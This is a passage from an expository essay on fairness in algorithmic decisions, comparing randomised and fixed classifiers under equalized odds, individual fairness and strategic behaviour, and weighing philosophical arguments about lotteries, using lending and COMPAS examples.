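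Their successful COMPAS test, mentioned earlier, used the scores of 6,150 defendants and ProPublica's division into low and higher risk. In a second test, they used a national survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, for an imagined lender with k = 10. They equalised only true positive rates between people with more and less education. Before the adjustment, the lender would have approved 79.5% of reliable payers in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other. Afterwards it approved 72.7% in both, and its loss rose by about 3%. Keeping the scores calibrated did not increase the loss. Leaving sensitive features out of the model, a common alternative, raised the lender's loss by 14% compared with the original scores and lowered the approval rates for reliable payers to 60.3% and 51.8%.

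The guarantee depends on the cutoff. The scores in the lending example work for any cutoff above 39.1% and up to 60.9%, but a cautious lender with a cutoff of 82% would refuse everybody. Reich and Vijaykumar can design scores for a range of cutoffs, with some loss of accuracy. A wider range leaves fewer error rates to choose from, though more accurate predictions increase the number.

Equal error rates also leave the same decision more reliable for one group than for the other. In the lending example, an approved applicant has a 77.8% chance of repaying in group A and a 60.9% chance in group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead uses calibrated scores to make decisions equally reliable in both groups, which generally makes the error rates unequal. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the scores become less accurate. For example, if the scores are within 3 percentage points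 of the true probabilities, the share of approved applicants who repay can differ between the groups by at most 6 points.

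## Similar people, different odds

Error rates and calibration describe groups, but an applicant may care more about whether somebody much like her had the same chance of a loan. Randomised rules can give similar applicants quite different chances, but fixed rules can create even larger gaps.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned it into a mathematical condition in 2012. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, write it as a limit on how fast a person's chances may change with their features:

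|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α × d(x, x′) + β

Here f(x) is the chance of a positive decision for a person with features x, and d(x, x′) measures how different two people are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number α limits how much chances may differ per unit of distance, and β is an extra difference allowed however similar the two people are. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 100, distance is the difference in score divided by 100, α is 2 and β is 0. The chances of two applicants one point apart may then differ by at most 2 percentage points.

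A fixed rule gives each applicant a chance of either 0 or 100%, so unless it gives everybody the same decision, two neighbouring applicants somewhere on the scale have chances 100 points apart. Wu and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, any such rule fails this condition for every β below 1. Picking one of several fixed rules at random helps only in proportion to their number. With 20 rules, some nearly identical pair of people still has at least a 5% chance of getting opposite decisions from whichever rule the bank picks.

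The definition therefore relies on randomised decisions, although critics often cite the principle against them. The two uses are compatible because "treatment" can mean a person's chance or their result. If a bank tosses a separate coin for each of two identical applicants, their chances are equal, but half the time one gets a loan and the other doesn't. The coin tosses still count as fair under the formal condition because it applies only to the chances.

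Individual fairness also leaves open who counts as similar. Small and colleagues assume that people from different protected groups are too different to compare, since equalized odds gives each group its own thresholds. In the lending example, an applicant the model accepts is certain to get a loan in group B but has a five-in-six chance in group A. On this assumption, individual fairness does not apply to that difference.

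### One chance for very different scores

Small and colleagues tested the two-threshold rule on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. In their main example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. The 50% chance is open only to white applicants. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can get.

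They found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. White men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of being labelled high-risk, though those at the top of this range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

Some of this would happen even without the draw. A single fixed threshold would produce a jump of 100 percentage points. The two-threshold rule splits that into two smaller jumps, including the one of 50 points at a score of 25.

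The two-threshold rule adds a range between the thresholds where a higher score doesn't improve the chance of a loan. An applicant who raises their score from 25 to 49.5 gains nothing. If the bank draws separately for each person, there is also a 25% chance that the applicant with 25 gets a loan and the one with 49.5 does not. Under a single threshold, an applicant never gets a loan when a higher-scoring member of the same group is refused.

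### Smoothing the odds

Small and colleagues replace the flat stretch with a curve that raises the chance of approval from 0% at the lower threshold to 100% at the upper one. If the flat rule used a chance p, the curve reaches p a fraction 1 − p of the way between the thresholds, which keeps the average chance over that range of scores at p. With thresholds of 25 and 50 and p = 50%, the simplest version is a straight line that rises 4 percentage points per point of score. An applicant who scores 26 then has a 4% chance, and one who scores 49.5 has a 98% chance. The thresholds and p must still make the groups' error rates match.

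Small and colleagues tried four curve shapes. On both datasets, accuracy within each group stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the flat rule's, as expected, since the groups' error rates barely changed. The remaining gaps in error rates between groups were also below 0.03 points, compared with 28 points for credit and 15 for COMPAS when each group had its most accurate single threshold.

The curves differ much more in steepness. The table gives the fastest rise in an applicant's chance, in percentage points per point of credit score. This figure is infinite for the flat rule because of the jumps.

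| Group | Straight lines | Quadratic | Cubic | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Asian | 14.8 | 11.5 | 26.5 | 6.4 |
| Black | 22.2 | 41.6 | 33.8 | 9.2 |

So the curves meet the individual fairness condition for some α, but for black applicants that α may be large. Under the quadratic curve, one point of credit score can matter almost as much as the 50-point jump did for white applicants. The fourth-order curve is the gentlest, but unless p is between 40% and 60%, a better score can lower an applicant's chance.

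Smoothing also tends to put more people into the draw. The table divides group A in the lending example by score. The strict threshold is now a score of 80 and the lax threshold is 40, and the counts match those given earlier.

| Score | Repayers | Defaulters | Chance with a coin toss | Average chance with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 270 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 to 79 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 87.5% |
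| 60 to 69 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 50 to 59 | 70 | 60 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 40 to 49 | 50 | 80 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Below 40 | 30 | 180 | 0% | 0% |

The coin toss approves 420 repayers (70%) and 120 defaulters (30%), which matches group B. The straight line gives applicants with higher scores better odds, so it approves about 440 repayers (73%) and 95 defaulters (24%). That is better for the bank, but it breaks equalized odds. To bring A back to B's rates, the bank has to start the line below 40 or end it above 80, which usually means more than half of A's applicants face a draw.

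### The individual odds condition

Small and colleagues also propose a condition called equalised individual odds to address the 97.2% problem. It requires that any chance the rule gives someone in one group also be available, at some score, in every other group. The flat rule fails this condition whenever two groups have different values of p.

They report that the smooth curves satisfy this condition, but taken literally, the curves don't. In the credit study, Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the best shared point, so their group kept a single threshold at a score of 30. Each of them could only have a chance of 0 or 100%, whereas the curves gave everyone else chances in between. The same was true of black men in the COMPAS study.

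It is unclear how much this matters. Small and colleagues themselves call the condition relatively weak, and a bank could satisfy it by offering the missing chance at a score that hardly anyone has. A Hispanic applicant also seems to lose nothing by never facing a draw, unless she would be refused outright at a score where a white applicant gets a chance.

### Removing the draw by hashing

Another response is to derandomise the rule, replacing it with a fixed one that has nearly the same overall rates. Cotter and colleagues give several reasons for doing this. Some practitioners object to random decisions on ethical grounds. Randomised classifiers are hard to debug, test and visualise, and they complicate the systems that run them. People can also exploit them by trying repeatedly. If a randomised spam filter stops 99% of copies of a message, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance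 of getting at least one through.

Their main method uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. For a bank, it would work as follows:

1. Sort applications into clusters. Each distinct application can be its own cluster.
2. Pick a hash function at random, once, and keep it. It assigns each cluster a number between 0 and 1, and one cluster's number carries no information about another's.
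3. Approve an application if its intended chance of approval is at least its cluster's number.

Suppose an applicant should have a 50% chance of approval and her application hashes to 0.62. The bank refuses her because 0.62 is above 0.5, and it would refuse her again if she resubmitted the same application. But about half of the applicants with a 50% chance have a number of 0.5 or lower, so the bank approves about half of them, as intended.

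Cotter and colleagues prove that the error in each group's rates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clusters, if the clusters are about the same size. They also prove that no fixed rule can approximate a random draw well when many people look exactly alike, so hashing wouldn't help in the lending example if the bank saw only each applicant's group and the model's answer.

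Hashing worked well with richer data. Cotter and colleagues trained randomised classifiers on six datasets to give a protected group and the whole population similar true positive rates at four fixed false positive rates. On new data, hashing changed the gaps in true positive rates by at most 3 percentage points. Approving everyone whose chance of approval exceeded one half changed the gaps by up to 11 points, with the largest change in a task of predicting which law students would pass the bar exam.

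Hashing helps less with the other problems. A spammer can add a space to a message and get a new number, and an applicant whose income changes by a dollar can get a new decision. Larger clusters would make this less common, since everyone in a cluster shares a number, but would also make the group rates less accurate. Somebody also has to decide which applications are similar enough to share a cluster.

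### Opposite decisions for near-identical people

Wu and colleagues show how badly hashing can do on individual fairness by constructing a set of very similar people, half with a chance of approval just above 50% and half just below. The randomised classifier satisfies the individual fairness condition with α = 1 and β = 0, the strictest setting they consider. After hashing, every pair of people in the set has close to a 50% chance of getting opposite decisions. A separate coin toss for each person would do the same, so they call hashing almost maximally unfair.

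This is a worst case, because disagreement is most common when chances are near 50%. In the lending example, group A's accepted applicants have a five-in-six chance, so two similar people among them would get opposite decisions 28% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also judge the two classifiers by different tests. They judge the randomised one by the difference between two people's chances, but the hashed one by how often two people's results differ. By the second test, a classifier that draws separately for each person does as badly as hashing. Hashing doesn't produce more opposite decisions than the lottery it replaces, but its decisions stay the same each time the classifier is run.

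Wu and colleagues describe an alternative that passes the second test and preserves individual fairness at least as well as any other method. The bank draws one number between 0 and 1 for all applicants and approves everyone whose intended chance is at least that number. Two people with chances of 50% and 52% then get opposite decisions only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time.

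But everybody's result now depends on one draw, which can be disastrous for group rates. In the lending example, group A's applicants have a chance of 5/6 if the model accepts them and 1/6 if it rejects them. A single random threshold gives these results:

| Number drawn | Probability | Repayers approved in A | Defaulters approved in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | 1/6 | 100% | 100% |
| Between 1/6 and 5/6 | 2/3 | 80% | 20% |
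| Above 5/6 | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |

The averages are 70% and 30%, so the rule satisfies equalized odds in expectation, but group A's actual rates never match those averages. One time in three, the bank approves or refuses the whole group, while group B stays at 70% and 30%.

Wu and colleagues' own method is a compromise. It uses a locality-sensitive hash, which puts two people in different clusters with a probability equal to the distance between them, so people are more likely to share a number the more similar they are. The method raises α by at most one half and β by an amount that the designer can make small. In one example, the original classifier has α = 1 and β = 0. The fixed classifier then has at least a 75% chance of treating alike at least 76% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05, which still allows opposite decisions for almost a quarter of these very similar pairs. The method works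 only for distance measures that have such a hash, and the designer still has to choose a measure that captures who is relevantly similar.

### A fixed rule can match any lottery

Hashing approximately matches the group rates of a randomised rule, but a much older theorem shows that an exact match is possible if features vary continuously. In *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) studied a statistician who must make a decision from data without knowing which of several distributions the data came from. They proved that if there are finitely many distributions and none of them gives any single data point a positive probability, every randomised decision rule has a fixed counterpart with the same expected loss under each distribution.

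In lending, the distributions are those of the features among repayers and defaulters in each group, four in all. Let h(x) be the chance of approval under any randomised rule. The theorem implies that there is a set S of feature values such that, in all four populations at once:

share of people whose features are in S = average of h(x)

A bank that approves exactly the people in S has the same true and false positive rates as the lottery, and so the same accuracy. Dvoretzky and colleagues add that the fixed rule never has to refuse someone the lottery was certain to approve, or approve someone it was certain to refuse. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005), in *On Dvoretzky--Wald--Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, extended the theorem to much more general sets of possible decisions and to any measurable loss function.

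For a single group and a continuous score, one can find such a set by hand. Group A's applicants with scores between 40 and 79 faced a coin toss. A window that slides up this range, always just wide enough to contain half of the repayers, contains more than half of the defaulters at the bottom and fewer than half at the top. Somewhere in between, it must contain exactly half of the defaulters too. With the numbers in the earlier table, this window runs from 50 to 69 and contains 150 of the 300 repayers and 100 of the 200 defaulters.

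The bank can therefore approve everyone with a score of 80 or more, refuse those between 70 and 79, approve those between 50 and 69, and refuse everyone below 50. Without any randomness, this rule approves 420 repayers and 120 defaulters, the same numbers that the coin toss approves on average.

This result qualifies the claim that fixed rules can't equalise error rates without becoming useless. The claim holds when the decision maker sees only a few types of people. Counting each group separately, Tang and Zhang's car example has four types and Agarwal and Deshpande's demographic parity example has three. The theorem doesn't apply to either example because every type has a positive probability. The claim also usually holds when a bank uses a single threshold for each group. It is false when a bank has continuous features and will accept any fixed rule. Real features are never perfectly continuous,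 since banks record income in whole dollars, and a bank has to estimate the distributions from samples, so the match is approximate, but it can still be close.

But the matching rule may be very hard to defend. The bank refuses all 120 applicants with scores from 70 to 79, of whom 100 would repay, and approves all 130 with scores from 50 to 59, of whom only 70 would. It could get the same error rates by approving scores of 70 to 79 and 40 to 49 and refusing those from 50 to 69, which would reverse the decision for all 500 people whom the coin toss affected. The theorem guarantees that a matching rule exists, but gives no reason to prefer one such rule to another.

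A better choice of window can't solve this. No single threshold for A can match B's error rates, and any other fixed rule based on the score must refuse some people in A while approving others in A with lower scores.

### Nearly deterministic classifiers

Recent work has tried to keep randomisation while letting chance decide very few cases. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses the same type of formula as Chzhen and colleagues, with 1/τ in place of β. If τ is 0.01 and there are two options, a tie gives each a 50% chance. An option whose loss plus penalties is lower by 0.01 gets a 73% chance, and one lower by 0.05 gets more than 99%, so most people get a nearly certain decision.

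To remove all randomness from the rule, the researchers give everyone the most likely option. For their other method, which builds fairness into training, they train one more classifier with the average penalties.

A more deterministic rule leaves fewer people's results to luck, but it also makes the odds change faster near a tie. Halving τ doubles the steepness of the curve, and as τ approaches zero the curve becomes a jump. A nearly deterministic classifier therefore comes close to failing individual fairness in the same way as a fully deterministic one. The researchers acknowledge that the group criteria they enforce may not address individual fairness.

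A small τ also weakens the guarantee on group fairness. One term in the researchers' bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to both τ and the square root of the sample size. If τ is halved, keeping that term the same requires four times as much data.

### When applicants can change their features

The 1951 theorem assumes that people's features stay the same whatever rule the bank adopts. But applicants may pay off a credit card or take a course to get past a threshold. Researchers call this problem strategic classification, and the theorem doesn't rule out an advantage for randomised rules here. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives examples in which a randomised classifier is more accurate than any fixed one. For instance, if people can switch freely between two sets of features, everyone will switch to whichever set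 gets approval under a fixed classifier. No fixed classifier can then tell people apart, but a randomised one sometimes can.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study how this behaviour affects similar people. Suppose a bank requires a score of 70, and a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by up to 10 points. An applicant with 60 makes the effort and gets the loan, while an applicant with 59.9 doesn't try and gets no loan. A difference of 0.1 points in the original score changes both the effort and the result. Zuo and Khalili prove that under mild conditions every useful fixed threshold creates such jumps.

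They avoid the jumps by drawing the threshold at random from a wide range. If the threshold has at most a 2% chance of falling in any one-point interval of scores, a one-point difference in score can change an applicant's chance by at most 2 percentage points. A linear program finds the most accurate distribution of thresholds within such a limit.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the data. Zuo and Khalili measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and penalises both kinds of mistake. They measured individual unfairness as the largest difference in chance between any two people per unit of distance between them.

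| | Credit scores, fixed | Credit scores, random | Law school, fixed | Law school, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.680 | 0.545 |
| Largest difference in chance per unit of distance | 4.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Gap in error rates between groups | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 36.2 points | 30.9 points |

The table shows the strictest limit tested on each dataset. With a looser limit, the gap in error rates on the law school data rose to 43.3 points, so making chances smoother doesn't reliably bring groups closer together. Zuo and Khalili note that they could add equalized odds as a constraint with a small change to their linear program, but they tested only demographic parity. On the credit data, the random thresholds had an F1 score of 0.818 and the fixed ones 0.857, with a gap in approval rates of about 11 points for both.

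Their guarantee has the same limitation as Wu and colleagues' single random threshold. In the model, applicants respond after the bank has drawn the threshold, and the costs and chances are averages over possible draws. An applicant who learns that her threshold is 70 faces the same jump as before, but at 70 instead of 60.

### Arbitrariness with and without a draw

Some of the unfairness that people attribute to random draws comes from equalized odds itself. To match group B's error rates, the bank must treat group A less accurately than the scores allow, refusing some of A's better prospects while approving some of its worse ones. A coin toss does this with a stated probability, which anyone can see and question. A fixed rule that refuses scores of 70 to 79 does it too, but an applicant who knows only her own result may never find out. An ordinary fixed threshold also creates a jump in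 the chance of approval, the largest possible, from zero to one.

Other problems come from the design of a particular lottery. One is the flat 50% chance for scores from 25 to 49.5. Replacing it with a smooth curve removes this problem, but the lottery then covers a wider range of scores.

A fresh random draw can give different decisions to two identical applications, or to the same application submitted on different days, whereas a fixed rule can't. Hashing restores this consistency, but an applicant refused because of her hash number is refused for a reason unrelated to repayment, and she will be refused again every time she submits the same details. Cotter and colleagues credit Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers who introduced equalized odds, with observing that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

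## Whether an equal chance of error is fair

A coin toss can be arbitrary and still fair. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, many people would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. In 2022 the philosopher Sune Holm argued that the theory behind such lotteries can also support fairness measures for algorithms. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, set out his reasoning as premises. Applied to the bank in the lending example, it goes:

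1. All applicants who would repay have an equal claim to a loan.
2. When a lender can't meet every equal claim, it is fair to give everyone with that claim an equal chance.
3. Equal expected true positive rates give repayers in both groups an equal chance.
4. Equal expected true positive rates are therefore fair.

A similar argument about people who would default supports equal false positive rates, although their claim to a loan is weaker, if they have one at all.

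### Why a lottery can be fair

Holm took his theory of lotteries from John Broome. Broome considered when fairness requires a random choice in *Selecting people randomly* (1984), and he developed his answer in *Fairness* (1990). He uses "claim" for a reason to give someone a good when that reason is also a duty owed to the person. A claim may come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude. On his account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction.

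When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy both claims equally is to give the kidney to nobody. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, explains that Broome accepts this. In his view, withholding the kidney would be perfectly fair but wrong, because claims also ought to be met, and this can outweigh fairness. A lottery is a compromise because it treats the patients equally in the procedure but unequally in the result. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) applies the same weighing to a choice between saving one person and saving five. He thinks a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing.

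The bank faces a similar trade-off. It lends to 760 repayers if it follows the model, but to 700 if it uses the random draw that equalises error rates. If every repayer has a claim, the bank meets 60 fewer claims to treat the two groups more equally, and Broome's theory doesn't settle whether that is worth it.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known argument for valuing chances as well as outcomes. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, here called Ann and Ben. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism assumed that society should value a lottery at the average value of its possible outcomes. On that assumption, if it is equally good for either citizen to win, the coin toss is no better than giving the good to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave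 Ben a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, showed that a consistent theory can include Diamond's judgement. One of their functions multiplies the two people's expected benefits. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Those who think only outcomes count reply that the coin toss changes nothing that matters, because one person ends up with the good either way. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace this reply to State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. A common response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from losing because nobody considered you, and one can prefer the coin toss without giving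 up the principle. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe outcomes, or whether one can do so without contradiction.

Another objection is that the argument for tossing a coin applies again after the toss. Once Ann has won, she and Ben are still two identical people with one good between them, so they should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that Ben has had his chance, so the two no longer have equal rights to the good. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people often didn't reason this way. The most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances beforehand and then switch once the uncertainty was over. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, describes considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove in England began to allocate school places by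 lottery. Neither case involved an algorithm, so both are weak evidence of how loan applicants would react, but they suggest that people who support a lottery in principle may object to it once they know the result.

Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that has already taken place through accidents of birth and life. A bank could likewise argue that luck already determines which good borrowers its model misjudges. Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can make a second one unnecessary. But in the lending example the natural lottery is uneven, because the model misjudges 30% of B's repayers and only 20% of A's.

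Lotteries also prevent favouritism. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to "guard against partiality and oppression". Preventing favouritism is a weaker reason for a bank to use a draw, since a fixed rule also stops loan officers from favouring their friends.

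Some egalitarians accept that chances matter but want equal results too. *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* describes the view of Adler and Sanchirico, who would judge a policy partly by how equal people's actual well-being is likely to be. This view counts against the bank described earlier, which tosses one coin to choose its model for the year, because the actual error rates of its groups are never equal. Separate draws for each applicant would bring those rates much closer together.

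### Equal averages and unequal chances

Castro and Loi accept for the sake of argument that equal chances of error would be fair, but deny that equal error rates provide them. An error rate is a ratio for a whole group, and a fixed rule gives each person in the group a chance of error of either 0 or 100%, whatever that ratio is. They also point out that a system could have equal error rates for men and women, and for black and white people, while giving black women worse chances than everybody else.

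Random draws don't remove the problem. Under the rule that equalises error rates in the lending example, repayers have these chances of a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers the model accepts | 480 people, 83% each | 280 people, 100% each |
| Repayers the model rejects | 120 people, 17% each | 120 people, 0% each |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

No repayer in either group has a 70% chance of approval. There are repayers among both the applicants the model accepts and those it rejects, so to give every repayer the same chance, the bank would have to treat all these applicants alike. Taken literally, then, the argument from equal claims implies that the bank should ignore its model. The bank could, for instance, approve every applicant with probability 0.7, but half its decisions would then be wrong.

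A defender could say that chances depend on what a person knows. Equalized odds guarantees that an applicant who is sure she will repay, but does not know how the model scores her, can expect a 70% chance whichever group she belongs to. Castro and Loi suggest something similar when they note that the criteria give equal chances to "statistical individuals", such as the average man or woman who would repay. They think much work remains to show that such individuals have claims.

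In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro applies Broome's theory differently. He argues that a kidney lottery can be fair even if the laws of physics fix its result in advance, as long as nobody who lost would have won by having friends at the hospital. The result must not depend on attributes that are irrelevant to people's claims, as race and gender usually are.

The bank's draw does badly on this test. Suppose the model accepts an applicant from group A, but the bank then refuses her because of the draw. If the bank had recorded her as a member of B and the model's output had stayed the same, she would have received the loan. A fuller test would also account for how her job and income, and therefore the model's output, might have differed if she had belonged to B. That requires a causal explanation of how group membership affects people's lives, which error rates don't provide.

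### What the bank knows when it draws

Unlike the doctor with one kidney, who knows that both patients need it, the bank doesn't know which applicants would repay, so it can't hold a lottery among repayers. It has to draw lots among applicants who got the same answer from the model, some of whom would repay and some of whom would default. The next table shows what the bank knows about each kind of applicant and what chance it gives them.

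| Applicant | Share who would repay | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, model accepts | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Group B, model accepts | 60.9% | 100% |
| Group A, model rejects | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| Group B, model rejects | 22.2% | 0% |

If the strength of a claim depends on the evidence, the applicants with the strongest claims have a worse chance than those with clearly weaker ones. Broome thinks that unequal claims can call for a weighted lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. His critic Brad Hooker thinks that a much stronger claim should simply win. If you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to you without a draw. Piller argues that Broome's theory, properly understood, agrees with Hooker when claims are very unequal. Neither view would give A's accepted applicants a worse chance than B's.

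The argument for equal error rates therefore works only if people's claims depend on the true outcome, and Holm holds that they do. This is plausible, since an innocent defendant has a claim to go free even when the evidence points to her guilt, and a court that convicts her in good faith still fails to give her what it owes her. Castro and Loi find the idea intuitive but are not convinced by it. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, defend the more general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects. In lending, this principle supports equalized odds if the relevant feature is whether the borrower repays, but it may not if the relevant feature is how responsibly the borrower has handled money so far.

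The comparison with the innocent defendant is also imperfect. The defendant's innocence is already a fact at the time of the trial, whereas a borrower may default next year because she loses her job. It is hard to see how an event that hasn't happened, and may not yet be determined, could strengthen or weaken the borrower's claim today.

Even if repayment is what matters, repayers may not have equal claims. Castro gives the example of therapy vouchers for people at risk of reoffending, where those who would commit more crimes may need them more. Similarly, a repayer who needs a loan to keep her home may have a stronger claim than one who wants a boat, but equalized odds treats them both as repayers.

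The kidney case also involves scarcity, which the lending example does not. Without the draw, the bank would lend to all 560 group A applicants its model accepts. With the draw, it refuses about 93 of them, including 80 who would have repaid, and approves about 73 of the people the model rejects, of whom only 20 would repay. The bank turns the 80 away because its model makes more mistakes about group B, not so that somebody with an equal claim can have their loans.

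### Levelling down

Nobody in group B gains from those 80 refusals. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness measures likewise make every group worse off or bring better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They attribute this to what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". If a measure records only how performance is distributed between groups, making one group worse off counts as progress, even though the field's stated aim is to help disadvantaged groups. They conclude that researchers don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis that would justify levelling down in practice, and propose a framework centred on harms instead.

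One could reply that levelling down is fairer in one respect even if it is wrong overall. Broome's theory implies this, since he regards withholding a good from everybody as perfectly fair. But anyone who replies this way accepts most of the objection. The reply gives the bank a reason to equalise error rates without showing what good this did that could outweigh the loss to the 80 refused borrowers.

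A better answer is Hardt and colleagues' point that equalized odds gives the bank a reason to predict better for B. The loss in A would then be temporary, and B would eventually benefit. The strength of this argument depends on whether the bank can improve its predictions. If B's applicants have shorter credit histories, the improvement may take years or never come. In the meantime, the incentive harms the 80 refused borrowers as well as the bank, and the borrowers cannot improve the model.

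Levelling down can also help the other group when people are competing. Piller mentions rival firms that would rather see a public resource go to neither of them than to their competitor. If applicants from A and B run competing shops, refusing a loan to a shopkeeper in A might help one in B. This is a poor justification for refusing loans to good borrowers, but a stronger one for refusing university places or jobs, where people's prospects depend on how they compare with others.

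The bank could instead raise B's true positive rate to A's original 80%. If it sees only the model's answers, it can do this by approving a random third of the B applicants the model rejects. That would give loans to 40 more people who repay, but also to 140 more who default, and default can do lasting damage to borrowers as well as to the bank. The true positive rates would then be equal, but the false positive rates would be 20% in A and 53% in B.

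The objection has less force when neither group's achievable region contains the other's. For COMPAS, the best shared point described earlier would lower the false positive rate for black defendants from 45% to about 38%, so some people in the group ProPublica was concerned about would benefit. But the rate for white defendants would rise from 23.5% to about 38%. Many white defendants who would not have reoffended would be labelled higher risk by a random draw, and might go to jail as a result.

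A related worry is that the draw hides a weakness in the model without fixing it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, ask whether fairness measures are exempt from the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Fairness measures are not exempt in the lending example, where the gap in error rates shows that the model predicts less well for B. The draw closes that gap without improving the model's predictions for B.

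### Whether unequal error rates are unfair at all

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates need not give anyone a reason to complain. The discussion so far has assumed that they do. In his thought experiment, people receive coins at random, each labelled with its chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above one half. This method ignores which room people are in, and no other method can be expected to do as well. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair.

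Suppose room A has 12 people with a 0.75 coin and 8 with a 0.125 coin, while room B has 10 people with a 0.6 coin and 10 with a 0.4 coin. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The predictions have these properties:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
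| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Both equalized odds and its probabilistic version are violated, even though the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because room B has more people whose coins are close to even, which makes their flips harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the method can violate all except calibration within groups. He allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, for instance by suggesting that a model uses a stand-in for race.

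Equalising the error rates in this example would require strange predictions. Room A's error rates would have to rise to room B's. A predictor working only from the original yes-or-no predictions would have to randomly reverse 37% of the heads predictions and 30% of the tails predictions in room A. More than a third of the people holding a coin that lands heads three times out of four would get a prediction of tails. The expected number of correct predictions in room A would fall from 16 out of 20 to 12.

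The gap in error rates between Hedden's two rooms is due to luck, because chance decided which coins ended up in which room. How the coins happened to land doesn't affect the gap, since Hedden states his criteria as expectations rather than actual frequencies. Before people enter the rooms, the expected error rates are the same for both. A defender of equalized odds can say that the expectation should also cover the random assignment to rooms, in which case the method satisfies the criterion after all. Hedden takes the expectation after people have entered the rooms, which is closer to how an auditor examines real groups, since nobody assigns people to those at random.

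Hedden accepts that rooms differ from races, which have a history of oppression and influence people's features, but replies that one case of a fair method with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal rates. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper that questions whether his conclusion applies to people, on the ground that predictions about people are of a morally different type. The predictor in Hedden's example has all the relevant information about each coin from its label, whereas a lender has to judge an applicant by what similar people did in the past. A lender's model can therefore do worse for B because the bank has less data about people like them.

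This difference matters for the bank. If B's applicants really are harder to predict, their higher error rates resemble those in room B, and Hedden's argument applies fully. If the bank has simply collected too little information about B's applicants, they can reasonably complain about that, but a random draw among A's applicants doesn't address their complaint.

Hedden's argument also concerns predictions more than decisions. He suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to change how people act on a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. Someone can therefore agree with him about the coins and still want the bank's decisions to have equal error rates. Robert Long went further in 2021, arguing that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant and do not measure fairness.

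In 2020 Deborah Hellman argued that equally reliable predictions bear on what to believe about people, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat them. She defended a different error-rate measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which reflects how a decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision maker may be more cautious about one of them. She treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

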